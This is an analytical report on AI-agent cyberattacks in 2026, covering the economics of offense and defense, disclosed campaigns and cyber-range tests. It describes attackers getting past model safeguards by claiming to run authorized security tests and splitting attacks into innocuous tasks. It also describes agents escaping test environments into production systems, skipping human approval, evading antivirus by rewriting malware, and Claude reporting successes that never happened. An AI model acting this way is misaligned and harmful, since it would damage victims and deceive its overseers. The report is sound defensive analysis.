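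In November, El Español's *Ejércitos de agentes autónomos* (2026) reported that automated attacks were becoming too fast for human security teams, because people cannot process hundreds of access attempts at once. It described a plan by the consulting firm Accenture for semi-autonomous defense centers, whose agents would detect threats and contain incidents in seconds. Accenture sells such services. Ordinary software has long been able to count and block failed logins, so the important change would be letting an agent decide on its own to lock accounts or isolate systems.

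A defensive agent with that power could also do harm. *The rise of autonomous cyber warfare* (Sandle, 2026) suggests that the best-placed organizations may be those that can demonstrate that their agents act quickly, accurately and within clear limits, rather than those with the most agents. Abdullah Mohammed Al Shiba's column in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad, *مخاطر وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("The risks of AI agents", 2026), warns that an agent working from old or contradictory data will make decisions based on wrong results. For example, a security agent with an outdated staff list might lock out the administrators it needs.

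Another Arabic article points to a disadvantage for defenders that English-language commentary on Taiwan mostly missed. *من يحرس الحارس* ("Who guards the guard"), by Mohammed Mahdi Saleh (2026) and published by the Iraqi site Annabaa, discusses using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Drawing on Axios reporting, Saleh describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, it ran into restrictions on using some American models for security work, and used another model to help analyze the attack. The July attackers faced a similar obstacle but got around it by presenting their hacking as an authorized security test. If this is common, safeguards on AI models could slow honest defenders more than attackers who lie, but two incidents are too few to show how common it is.

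Both Arabic articles are original commentary on AI agents in general. Searches of Al Jazeera's Arabic site and Asharq Al-Awsat found no original analysis of the Taiwan attack, but these two outlets are only a small part of the Arabic press. Among English-language outlets in the Middle East, Egypt Independent republished Liu's CNN article and Al-Monitor republished the Reuters report by Blanchard and Satter.

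## Whether AI lowers the cost of attack more than the cost of defense

Testing Dream's claim that attack costs have collapsed while defense costs have not requires a way to measure both. Scholars have debated the cyber offense-defense balance for decades and still disagree about which side has the advantage, but their methods show what evidence the claim would need.

### How scholars measure the balance

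The simplest measure of the offense-defense balance is the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a standard military example in which a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense, so the balance is 3 to 1. The same ratio can describe hacking if everyone agrees on what counts as success, since scanning a nuclear regulator's website costs far less than getting inside its network.

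Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, also counts what each side stands to gain, comparing the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's. Slayton argues that this comparison makes sense only for a specific operation, with specific goals, between specific adversaries.

Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months. The largest expense was intelligence, because the details of how Iran ran its centrifuges were generally not on any computer. But both sides valued the nuclear program far more than they spent, so an expensive attack could still be worthwhile.

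Stuxnet is a poor guide to the cost of the July attack because stealing records is much easier than damaging machinery. But Slayton also found that skilled labor, rather than technology, accounted for most of the costs on both sides. AI agents can do some of that labor for defenders as well as attackers.

The damage from an attack doesn't show how much it would have cost to prevent. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes WannaCry, a 2017 attack that encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded ransom. The attack caused more than $4 billion in losses and brought in only about $250,000. But Microsoft had released a free update two months earlier, and any computer that had installed it was immune.

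Good data on attack costs are scarce. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that published estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of a million. Even a 99% fall in costs would be hard to detect in such scattered estimates. Lohn lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers, such as their freedom to choose whom to strike, and nine that it favors defenders, such as their ability to observe their own networks. After considering how AI might affect each, Lohn concludes that no single answer applies to the whole field.

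### When an attack is worth trying

An attacker who cares only about profit should attack when:

chance of success × value of success > cost of trying

An attack breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by the value of succeeding. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses the same rule to calculate how often defenders must block attacks to make them unprofitable.

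In a hypothetical example, a successful attack is worth $100,000, and AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $50,000 to $500.

| | Attempt costs $50,000 | Attempt costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even chance of success | 50% | 0.5% |
| Share of attempts defenders must block | More than 50% | More than 99.5% |
| Smallest prize worth a 10% chance | $500,000 | $5,000 |

In the second row, the defense stops 90% of attempts. That would have been more than enough to make attacks unprofitable at the old price, but at the new, lower price the attacker still makes a large profit.

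The third row shows how lower costs make new targets worth attacking. A $50,000 attack on a small supplier with data worth $20,000 would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. At $500, the attacker needs a 2.5% chance of success to break even.

Murphy and Stone use "trailing-edge" for the organizations most at risk, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. Many have avoided serious attacks because skilled hackers were scarce and had better targets, and because some would-be attackers feared prosecution. AI weakens all these protections, since agents can do some of the skilled work and make it harder to tell who was responsible for an attack. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor login and 32% had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. *Sovereign by necessity?*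 (2026) extends the argument to countries that face stronger attackers but can't readily adopt AI defenses.

Taiwan's ministries were already worth attacking, as the long record of Chinese attacks on the island shows. Cheaper attacks probably matter more for town offices, schools and small government suppliers, which would rarely have been worth a skilled team's time.

AI may also make successful attacks more profitable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware because tailoring an attack to each victim cost too much. An AI agent can do that tailoring by reading a victim's files and working out what is most valuable.

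AI can make attacks easier without increasing the number of attempts against each target. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models a phishing campaign in which an attacker sends deceptive emails and needs one employee to click before anyone raises an alarm. Every extra email increases the chance of a click, but also of an alarm. With ordinary emails, which 3% of recipients click, the attacker does best by sending 26, and succeeds unnoticed 28% of the time. If AI raises the click rate to 30%, the best number falls to nine and the success rate rises to 84%. (The paper's formula gives 84% only if employees report 0.5% of the emails. With the 1.5% listed in its table for this case, the formula gives about 77%.) If automatic filters then improve enough to flag a quarter of the emails, the best number falls to two and the success rate returns to 28%.

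A person can easily write nine emails, so the saving on writing mainly affects organizations that attackers didn't think were worth nine carefully researched emails, rather than those they already target often. Writing was already almost free in 2022, when Lohn and Jackson generated a sample phishing email for less than half a cent. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of a tailored email at $0.002 to $0.004, which is about the same.

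The $500 in the example leaves out the cost of building the system. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) includes this fixed cost in its model of attackers who adopt AI, and it can change the result completely. Suppose a system costs $200,000 to build and $500 to run against each target. An attacker with one target worth $100,000 loses money even if the attack succeeds. With 100 such targets, the cost falls to $2,500 per target, and the attacker breaks even if 2.5% of the attacks succeed. With 1,000 targets, the attacker needs only 0.7% to succeed. AI therefore favors attackers who can reuse their tools or get tools that someone else has built.

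### What happens when both sides get more for their money

Defenders can also buy more with the same budget if AI makes their work cheaper. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when both sides' efforts grow together, the growth can help attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero-days. A system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

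expected zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because they will rarely find the same flaw. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the expected number drops back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

A defender who does not improve does much worse. If the attacker goes from finding one flaw to finding five while the defender still finds one, the expected number of zero-days rises to 4.5. Trailing-edge organizations are in roughly this position.

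The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest, whereas real software gains new ones with almost every release. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender, who can fix the flaws that both sides find.

The July attackers used no zero-days, but similar reasoning applies to forgotten test interfaces and predictable passwords. An agency has a limited number of these, and its staff can search for them with full access to its systems, which outside attackers lack. Slayton attributes most of the apparent advantage of attackers to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders, and the openings in July fit that description well.

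Newer models account for time, and most of them are less favorable to defenders. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats open flaws as a queue that defenders work through while attackers try to exploit the flaws still in it. If AI makes both sides four times faster, the typical length of the queue stays the same, but attackers succeed more often because everything happens faster. Defenders who only match the attackers' speed-up therefore suffer more damage than before. If only the attackers use AI, the queue also grows substantially.

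*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that the expected total number of successful exploits stays limited only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. A defender who speeds up only one still falls behind. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) similarly concludes that finding more flaws does little good once an organization has more than it can fix.

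*The Adversarial Discount* adds that attackers can use AI to wear down existing defenses. The more a defender has deployed, the more an attacker gains from this, so part of each new investment in defense is lost. This loss is limited because, in the model, each additional unit of attacker AI wears down less than the one before.

These models can show which conditions favor each side, but not which side is ahead today, because the modelers mostly had to choose the costs and speeds themselves. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), for example, sets the cost of an attack at 1, its value to the attacker at 4 and the defender's loss at 8, and calls these numbers illustrative rather than calibrated to data on real attacks.

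### Which defense costs AI reduces

Some defensive work has to be done only once for everybody. When a software company fixes a flaw, every customer can install the same update. Other work has to be repeated in every organization, and often on every system.

| Defensive work | Who pays | Effect of AI on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws in common software | The maker, once for all customers | Large cut in the cost of finding them |
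| Circulating warning signs of an attack | The first victim pays most | Probably modest |
| Testing and installing updates | Every organization, repeatedly | Some help, but people often still approve |
| Closing test interfaces and tightening logins | Every organization, system by system | AI can find them; staff must change them |
| Checking alerts and reported flaws | Every organization, daily | Could fall or rise |
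| Backups and recovery plans | Every organization | Probably small |

There is good evidence for the first row. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

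The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month also fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, and the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws, most of which attackers had never used. The number might have risen without those discoveries, but the study is stronger evidence that AI makes flaws easier to find than that it has already reduced attacks. The study also doesn't measure the firms' costs, and Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

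Such savings would have done little to help the Taiwanese agencies in July, because a software company's update could not have fixed the weaknesses in the agencies' own sites and passwords.

Before the attack, Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security warned that AI was lowering the cost of attacks and urged organizations to adopt multi-factor login, limit what each account can access, and switch off unnecessary external services and test interfaces, according to Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats*. These steps would have closed several of the openings that the agents used, but each agency had to find staff to carry them out.

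AI may even make some of defenders' recurring work more expensive. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a language model can write a convincing but false report of a software flaw in seconds, which an expert may then spend hours or days checking. It also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in the fixes they offer to software projects. With this method, attacking costs about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defenses catch only about 62% of attempts. The cost ratio is the most striking published figure in favor of Dream's claim, but it covers only one method, which does not appear in Dream's account of the events in July.

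### Testing the cost claim

Neither Dream nor the Taiwanese government appears to have published what the operator spent on AI models, computing or labor, or what the agencies spent on investigation and repair. The price of running agents depends heavily on which model they use, and according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, Dream recovered the software around the model but not the model's identity.

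Dream's figures allow a rough upper limit on one part of the cost, that of running the agents. Eight agents working nonstop for four days would have run for 768 agent-hours, not counting the software that coordinated them. At $5 per agent-hour, they would have cost less than $4,000 to run, and at $50, about $38,000. Both prices are hypothetical, and an operator with a free model and spare hardware might have paid much less.

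Labor could easily have cost more than computing. One person who spent three months building the system, at 160 hours a month and $45 an hour, would have added $21,600 to the cost. Nobody can say whether the attack was cheap without knowing how many people prepared it and how long they took.

Evidence from single tasks gives Dream's claim some support. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compared language models with human experts at turning security exercises into graphs, a step in analyzing how an attack and a defense might unfold. The models cost $0.05 to $0.64 per exercise, while the experts cost $22.50 to $67.50 and took 30 to 90 minutes. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that attackers could exploit known flaws with GPT-4, a much older model, for a few dollars per flaw. Some parts of an attack were therefore already very cheap well before July 2026.

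Making one task cheaper doesn't cut the cost of a whole operation by the same proportion. Suppose agents take over 80% of the work in a $50,000 attack and do it for a hundredth of the price. That part falls from $40,000 to $400, but people still do the other $10,000 of work, so the attack costs $10,400. With a prize of $100,000, the chance of success needed to break even falls from 50% to about 10%. This is a big drop, but the figure would be 0.5% if agents did all the work at a hundredth of the price. The work that still needs people now accounts for almost the entire cost.

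Defenders can save on analysis in the same way. AI doesn't consistently favor attackers in direct comparisons either. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems scored higher at repair than at attack in two of five private software environments, and lower in the other three. Those scores measure success rather than cost.

The first half of Dream's claim is therefore probably right about the labor of carrying out an attack, although how far that labor has fallen is unknown. The second half is wrong as a general statement, because large software companies can now find far more of their own flaws. It is much closer to true for a public agency with old systems and few security staff. Most of its costs recur for every system, and many depend on people who have to approve a change or check that it doesn't break anything. For agencies like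 that, AI has probably lowered the cost of attack more than the cost of defense.

### Why one attack cannot establish a ratio

Even full accounts from the July operator would not reveal the offense-defense balance, because they would cover only a success. If each attempt cost $10,000, a success on the first attempt would cost $10,000, but a success after failures against 49 other governments would cost $500,000 in total. Dream's archive documents a campaign against one government, and any failures elsewhere may never become public.

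Sensible attackers also choose weak targets. A break-in through a portal that gave a valid session to anyone who asked doesn't show what it would cost to break into a well-run agency. The defense budgets of the agencies that lost data don't show what adequate defense costs either, since the same money might have been enough if the agencies had spent part of it on a second login check.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's work suggests that the ratio of attackers' costs to defenders' costs changes with the level of spending. A government that doubled its security budget might force attackers to spend twice as much, or ten times as much, depending on how many vulnerabilities remained. Estimating the ratio would therefore require cost data from many attacks, including failed ones, against organizations that had spent different amounts on defense.

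## What other attacks and tests show about AI hacking

Other attacks can show whether the Taiwan case was unusual. Controlled tests can provide a count of failures, which attacks rarely do.

### Thirty targets and a handful of successes

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, to attack roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one in six targets if a handful means five.

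The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were running a defensive test. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People decided when to move from scouting to attack, when to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and what data to take.

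These approvals took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on the results.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that this figure met with skepticism. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not the hours that operators spent building their software or working by hand with other tools.

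Claude also reported successes that had not happened. It listed passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By the following July, the Taiwan operator had at least partly addressed this problem by using separate agents to retest each finding.

### One operator, with and without agents

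The lone operator known as knaithe let agents run some attacks and carried out others by hand, which allows a rare comparison between the two. Unit 42 recovered the log of an autonomous session from May 7, 2026, in which Hermes Agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The investigators found no human instructions after the initial task.

The agent started with a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 copies of the tool online, one of which ran a vulnerable version, but that copy lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent dropped the tool as too rare. It then compared ten families of software and picked an automation tool with about 647,000 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack on this tool required a form that anyone could use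 without logging in. The agent found no such form, even after scanning more than 50 further systems, and had not broken into any system when the recovered session ended.

The operator's confirmed successes, three data thefts and control over 11 servers, all came from manual work. The most persistent attack, against a government body in Malaysia, was also manual and lasted several days.

This contrast isn't a fair test of agents against people, because the manual attacks used other flaws in other products. An agent that started with those flaws might have succeeded too. Success rates can't be compared either, because Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets without separating the autonomous attempts from the manual ones, and the operator had deleted a further list of targets.

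Unit 42 also says that the agent's margin of failure was narrow because only the targets' settings stopped it, but that is true of most failed attacks. One of those settings was a login requirement, which is an ordinary defense. The company's claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of targeting analysis in minutes is hard to reconcile with a check of about 40 addresses, which a short script could also do quickly. The agent's more impressive work was dropping a poor target and choosing a better one without help.

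### The finance ministry in Thailand

Less than a week after the last wave in Taiwan, an operator was using Hermes Agent inside Thailand's finance ministry. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), by Hunt.io and the journalist Bob Diachenko, is based on 585 files that the operator left in three open folders on a server in Hong Kong between July 9 and 13. The agent ran in a mode that skips requests for human approval. It looked for ways to gain higher privileges on the ministry's computers and listed files, including personnel records dating back to 2012.

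Hunt.io calls the attack "largely driven" by the agent, but the files don't fully support that. The agent's results folder held five logs, all from after the break-in, and Hunt.io could not tell how the operator had got in. The other files include many attack scripts written for the ministry's systems, and a person could have run these scripts by hand. The operator placed at least one hidden control program on a ministry web server. Hunt.io found no evidence that the documents left the network.

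One such framework had already reached Thailand in July, so Tenable was too cautious when it predicted in August that they would spread beyond Taiwan within three to six months.

### The 31-second correction

The best measurement of an agent's speed in a real attack comes from JADEPUFFER, the database extortion operation that Sysdig investigated (Clark, 2026). The agent had reached a company's database server and was trying to create an administrator account for itself. Twelve seconds after its first login failed, it was testing two possible causes at once. At 31 seconds it deleted the faulty account and created a new one, and at 42 seconds the login worked.

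The agent had caused this failure itself. Its first program had probably stored an empty password because the program couldn't find software it needed. Repairing its own code in 31 seconds is impressive, but it doesn't show how fast an agent can get past a defense. The agent also spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database into the computer that ran it, and Clark doesn't describe it finding one.

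The attack did serious damage but was badly done as extortion. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals, then deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the data. The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin manuals. The agent may have reproduced it from its training data, although the address also belongs to a working wallet that the operator could control.

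Clark concludes that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. But the agent entered the database with an administrator password, and Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from. If a person supplied it, the agent may have skipped the hardest part of the attack.

The first server that the agent attacked, before it moved on to the database, may also have been a decoy. Clark doesn't say so, but the report mentions "planted" text that the agent read and acted on, and describes a file as landing inside a "jail", a common term for an isolated environment. The operator later returned to the same server with ransomware designed to destroy trained AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. Someone who had recognized a decoy would probably have stayed away. The damage to the second server was still real,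 but breaking into a decoy is weak evidence of an agent's ability, because the decoy's owners want attackers to get in.

### Cases disclosed since September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several, the agents did more than in the 2025 campaign, and more of the attacks succeeded.

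A Russian-speaking operator, whose methods were consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI ran much of the phishing and helped extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also tested the operator's malware against security products and, if one detected it, rewrote it until it went undetected. The operator mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. The operator stole email from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

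Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, were faster. One of them broke into a software provider and in about 34 hours extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 corporate customers. Agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, a single stolen developer token led to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

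A third group, of Chinese-speaking operators, targeted about 50 organizations and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its agents also searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One line of this research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in its own laboratory, but Anthropic does not say that all the possible zero-days were real.

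Two members of that group were undergraduates, but they were hardly beginners. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. A lone hacktivist who attacked European political parties may be better evidence that AI turns beginners into capable attackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also highlights this case. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access to AI models, so somebody else paid for the computing.

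The attackers used several of Anthropic's models, but none of the hacking involved its strongest, Fable and Mythos. Tests are therefore the only good evidence of what the best AI can do.

### Tests on simulated networks

The British government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and counts how often a model can take one over without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

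| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Full successes | Defense during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None active |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None active |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | None active |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None active |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automatic protection on computers |
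| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automatic protection on computers |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automatic protection on computers |

The spring results, which include figures from a later AI Security Institute update, come from small samples. With ten attempts each, chance could easily produce the gap between 3 and 6 successes on The Last Ones. Chance can't explain the December results, in which OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding every time from one generation to the next. But a model with a true success rate of about 80% could still succeed 12 times in a row.

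Zero Energy was also a harder test. The network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a route through it, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, management and research. The models started without an account and had to gain control of the research section's Windows systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes how they formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6 Astra's total is 11 because an equipment fault stopped the twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

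The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These prices also allow a rough estimate of what the agents in Taiwan cost to run. Both Astra models cost between $10 and $11 per hour, so eight agents working nonstop for four days would cost about $8,000. The operator may have used a much cheaper model, but the estimate suggests that computing was a minor expense for anyone with a government's budget and affordable for many others.

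Several features of Zero Energy made the models' task easier. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. No security team was watching, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. One standard Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. The designers had also misconfigured a router, which let the models pose as computers inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The 12 successes are therefore better evidence of what a model can do from a foothold inside a network than of its ability to get in from outside.

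In other ways the test may have been harder than attacking a real ministry. Zorz notes that the range had no real users and no old, forgotten systems. The agents in Taiwan got in through forgotten systems and employees' weak passwords.

The institute also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate would make tasks almost three times as long, and the second almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The February estimate allowed a model 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that it reads and writes. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used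 73.1 million, so part of the apparent jump in ability may come from letting models work for longer.

A model can take over every copy of one simulated network and still fail against most well-made products. The security company Irregular tests models on real programs and devices, without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

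### What changes when someone defends

Almost none of these tests include a defender. A model can make a thousand noisy requests without consequence in a network where nobody reads the alerts, but the same requests could end the attack in a defended network. Success rates from undefended ranges are therefore closer to an upper limit for a given model and budget, although a skilled person guiding the agent could raise them.

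The security company Alias Robotics, the University of Naples Federico II and the training platform CYBER RANGES have tested AI attackers against AI agents that defended the network by closing off connections and changing rules during the intrusion. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, which means the defenders stopped at least 45% of attacks in every setup. Another description of the same work gives a reduction *of* 0 to 55%, a much weaker result, since it means the defenders made no difference in some setups. Alias Robotics sells AI security, so the weaker result deserves at least equal weight until the underlying figures show which is correct.

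Either version shows that the outcome varied widely from one network to another, as it probably would between well-run and badly run government agencies.

### The attacks nobody sees

The known cases are a skewed sample of real attacks, because several came to light after operators left their files on the open internet. In knaithe's case, Unit 42 found that Hermes Agent, acting on a message from its operator, had exposed the files by starting a file server in the operator's main folder, which made everything in it public.

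| Case | How it became known | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Archive of the agents' files online | Work on other computers; other targets |
| knaithe | Agent published its operator's folder | Targets in a deleted list |
| Thailand | Three open folders | How the operator got in |
| JADEPUFFER | Sysdig captured the agent's code | Operator's instructions; source of the password |
| Anthropic's cases | Activity on Claude accounts | Work done without Claude |

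Careless operators are bound to be overrepresented in such a collection. Suppose 100 people attack governments with agents, and only ten carelessly expose their files. If two of those ten succeed, an investigator who sees only their files will estimate a success rate of 20%. If half of the 90 careful attackers also succeed, the true rate is 47%. The estimate can also be too high, because a failed attack by a careful operator leaves no victim to report it and no files to find.

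Exposed files still have one advantage over a victim's announcement as evidence, because they include failures. Without knaithe's logs, the public might have learned only about the successful manual attacks. Such files can show how often agents fail within one campaign, but not how many campaigns fail altogether.

Selection also weakens an argument that Tenable makes about the barrier to entry. Tenable found that the Taiwan operator, knaithe and JADEPUFFER had strikingly similar abilities and explains this by the free tools that they share. For JADEPUFFER this is a guess, since Sysdig could not see how its operator had configured the agent. The similarity could also arise because investigators find operators of a certain kind. Hunt.io can search the internet for the distinctive traces of Hermes Agent's control panel, and a search for publicly readable Hermes output returned 575 results. Searches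 like this will turn up more Hermes users, and will miss an attacker with a private framework and a locked server. (Most of the exposed panels probably belong to ordinary users.)

AI companies also select from the cases they see. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and presents them as the most notable and novel. A separate Anthropic study examined 832 banned accounts, which were the ones with enough detail to assess, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. The study found that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. But an attacker who asks a model two quick questions leaves little detail, so the sample favors people who used AI heavily.

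Reports from victims avoid some of these problems, and in Britain they changed during the autumn. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still seen no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

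These statements can be reconciled. If attackers switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total number of attacks stays the same. These attackers can also guess passwords or reuse stolen ones, which doesn't exploit a software flaw. Coverage of the agency's statement gives no counts, and after a summer of publicity, victims may be more likely to recognize AI in an attack. The statement is still the best sign so far that the known cases are part of a broader increase, because organizations in several sectors reported the incidents themselves. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that Artex, the attack framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission.

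### How far the cases and the tests agree

Both real attacks and tests show that attackers' tools became much more capable between late 2025 and late 2026. In the 2025 campaign, people approved every move from scouting to attack, and Claude invented results. By the summer of 2026, agents were fixing their own mistakes during live attacks and working through government networks without asking for approval. In tests, the best models took over a weak simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. About eight months later, the best models took over a strong one every time.

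The attacks and tests are much less consistent in how attackers use that ability. The Astra models devised new techniques against a hardened network, whereas most real attackers have relied on weaknesses defenders have known about for years. The National Cyber Security Centre found that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent British attacks were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical hacker could not already get. The Chinese-speaking group that hunted for zero-days is an exception to this pattern.

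Attackers may have little reason to use advanced methods while simple ones work. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Even capable models took the easy route when there was one. If agencies close those routes, the advanced abilities seen in tests will matter more.

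The gap also exists because attackers mostly use open models, or commercial ones whose safeguards they have to evade. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open models were six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking, and its later tests found them less far behind. It warns that these results do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If they do, and are no further behind than they were in 2025, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, by about the autumn of 2027 and perhaps sooner.

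## What government network monitoring has to detect

Most tests of AI hacking take place on networks where nobody reads the alerts. Taiwan's agencies have people monitoring theirs, and a national system combines what the agencies see. But the first known alert about the July attack went out more than two weeks after the AI agents had finished.

### From a log entry to a national warning

Monitoring starts with the logs that servers, firewalls and login services keep of requests, connections and logins. Sensors also record network traffic and the programs running on individual computers. An organization usually collects these records in a single searchable security information and event management (SIEM) system, which raises an alert when records match a detection rule.

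Security teams keep many detection rules broad so that they miss fewer attacks. In the network records that Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a rule that reported successful logins to a mail server produced 433 of the 1,247 alerts in their sample. Such alerts are accurate, because the logins did happen, but the logins are almost always harmless.

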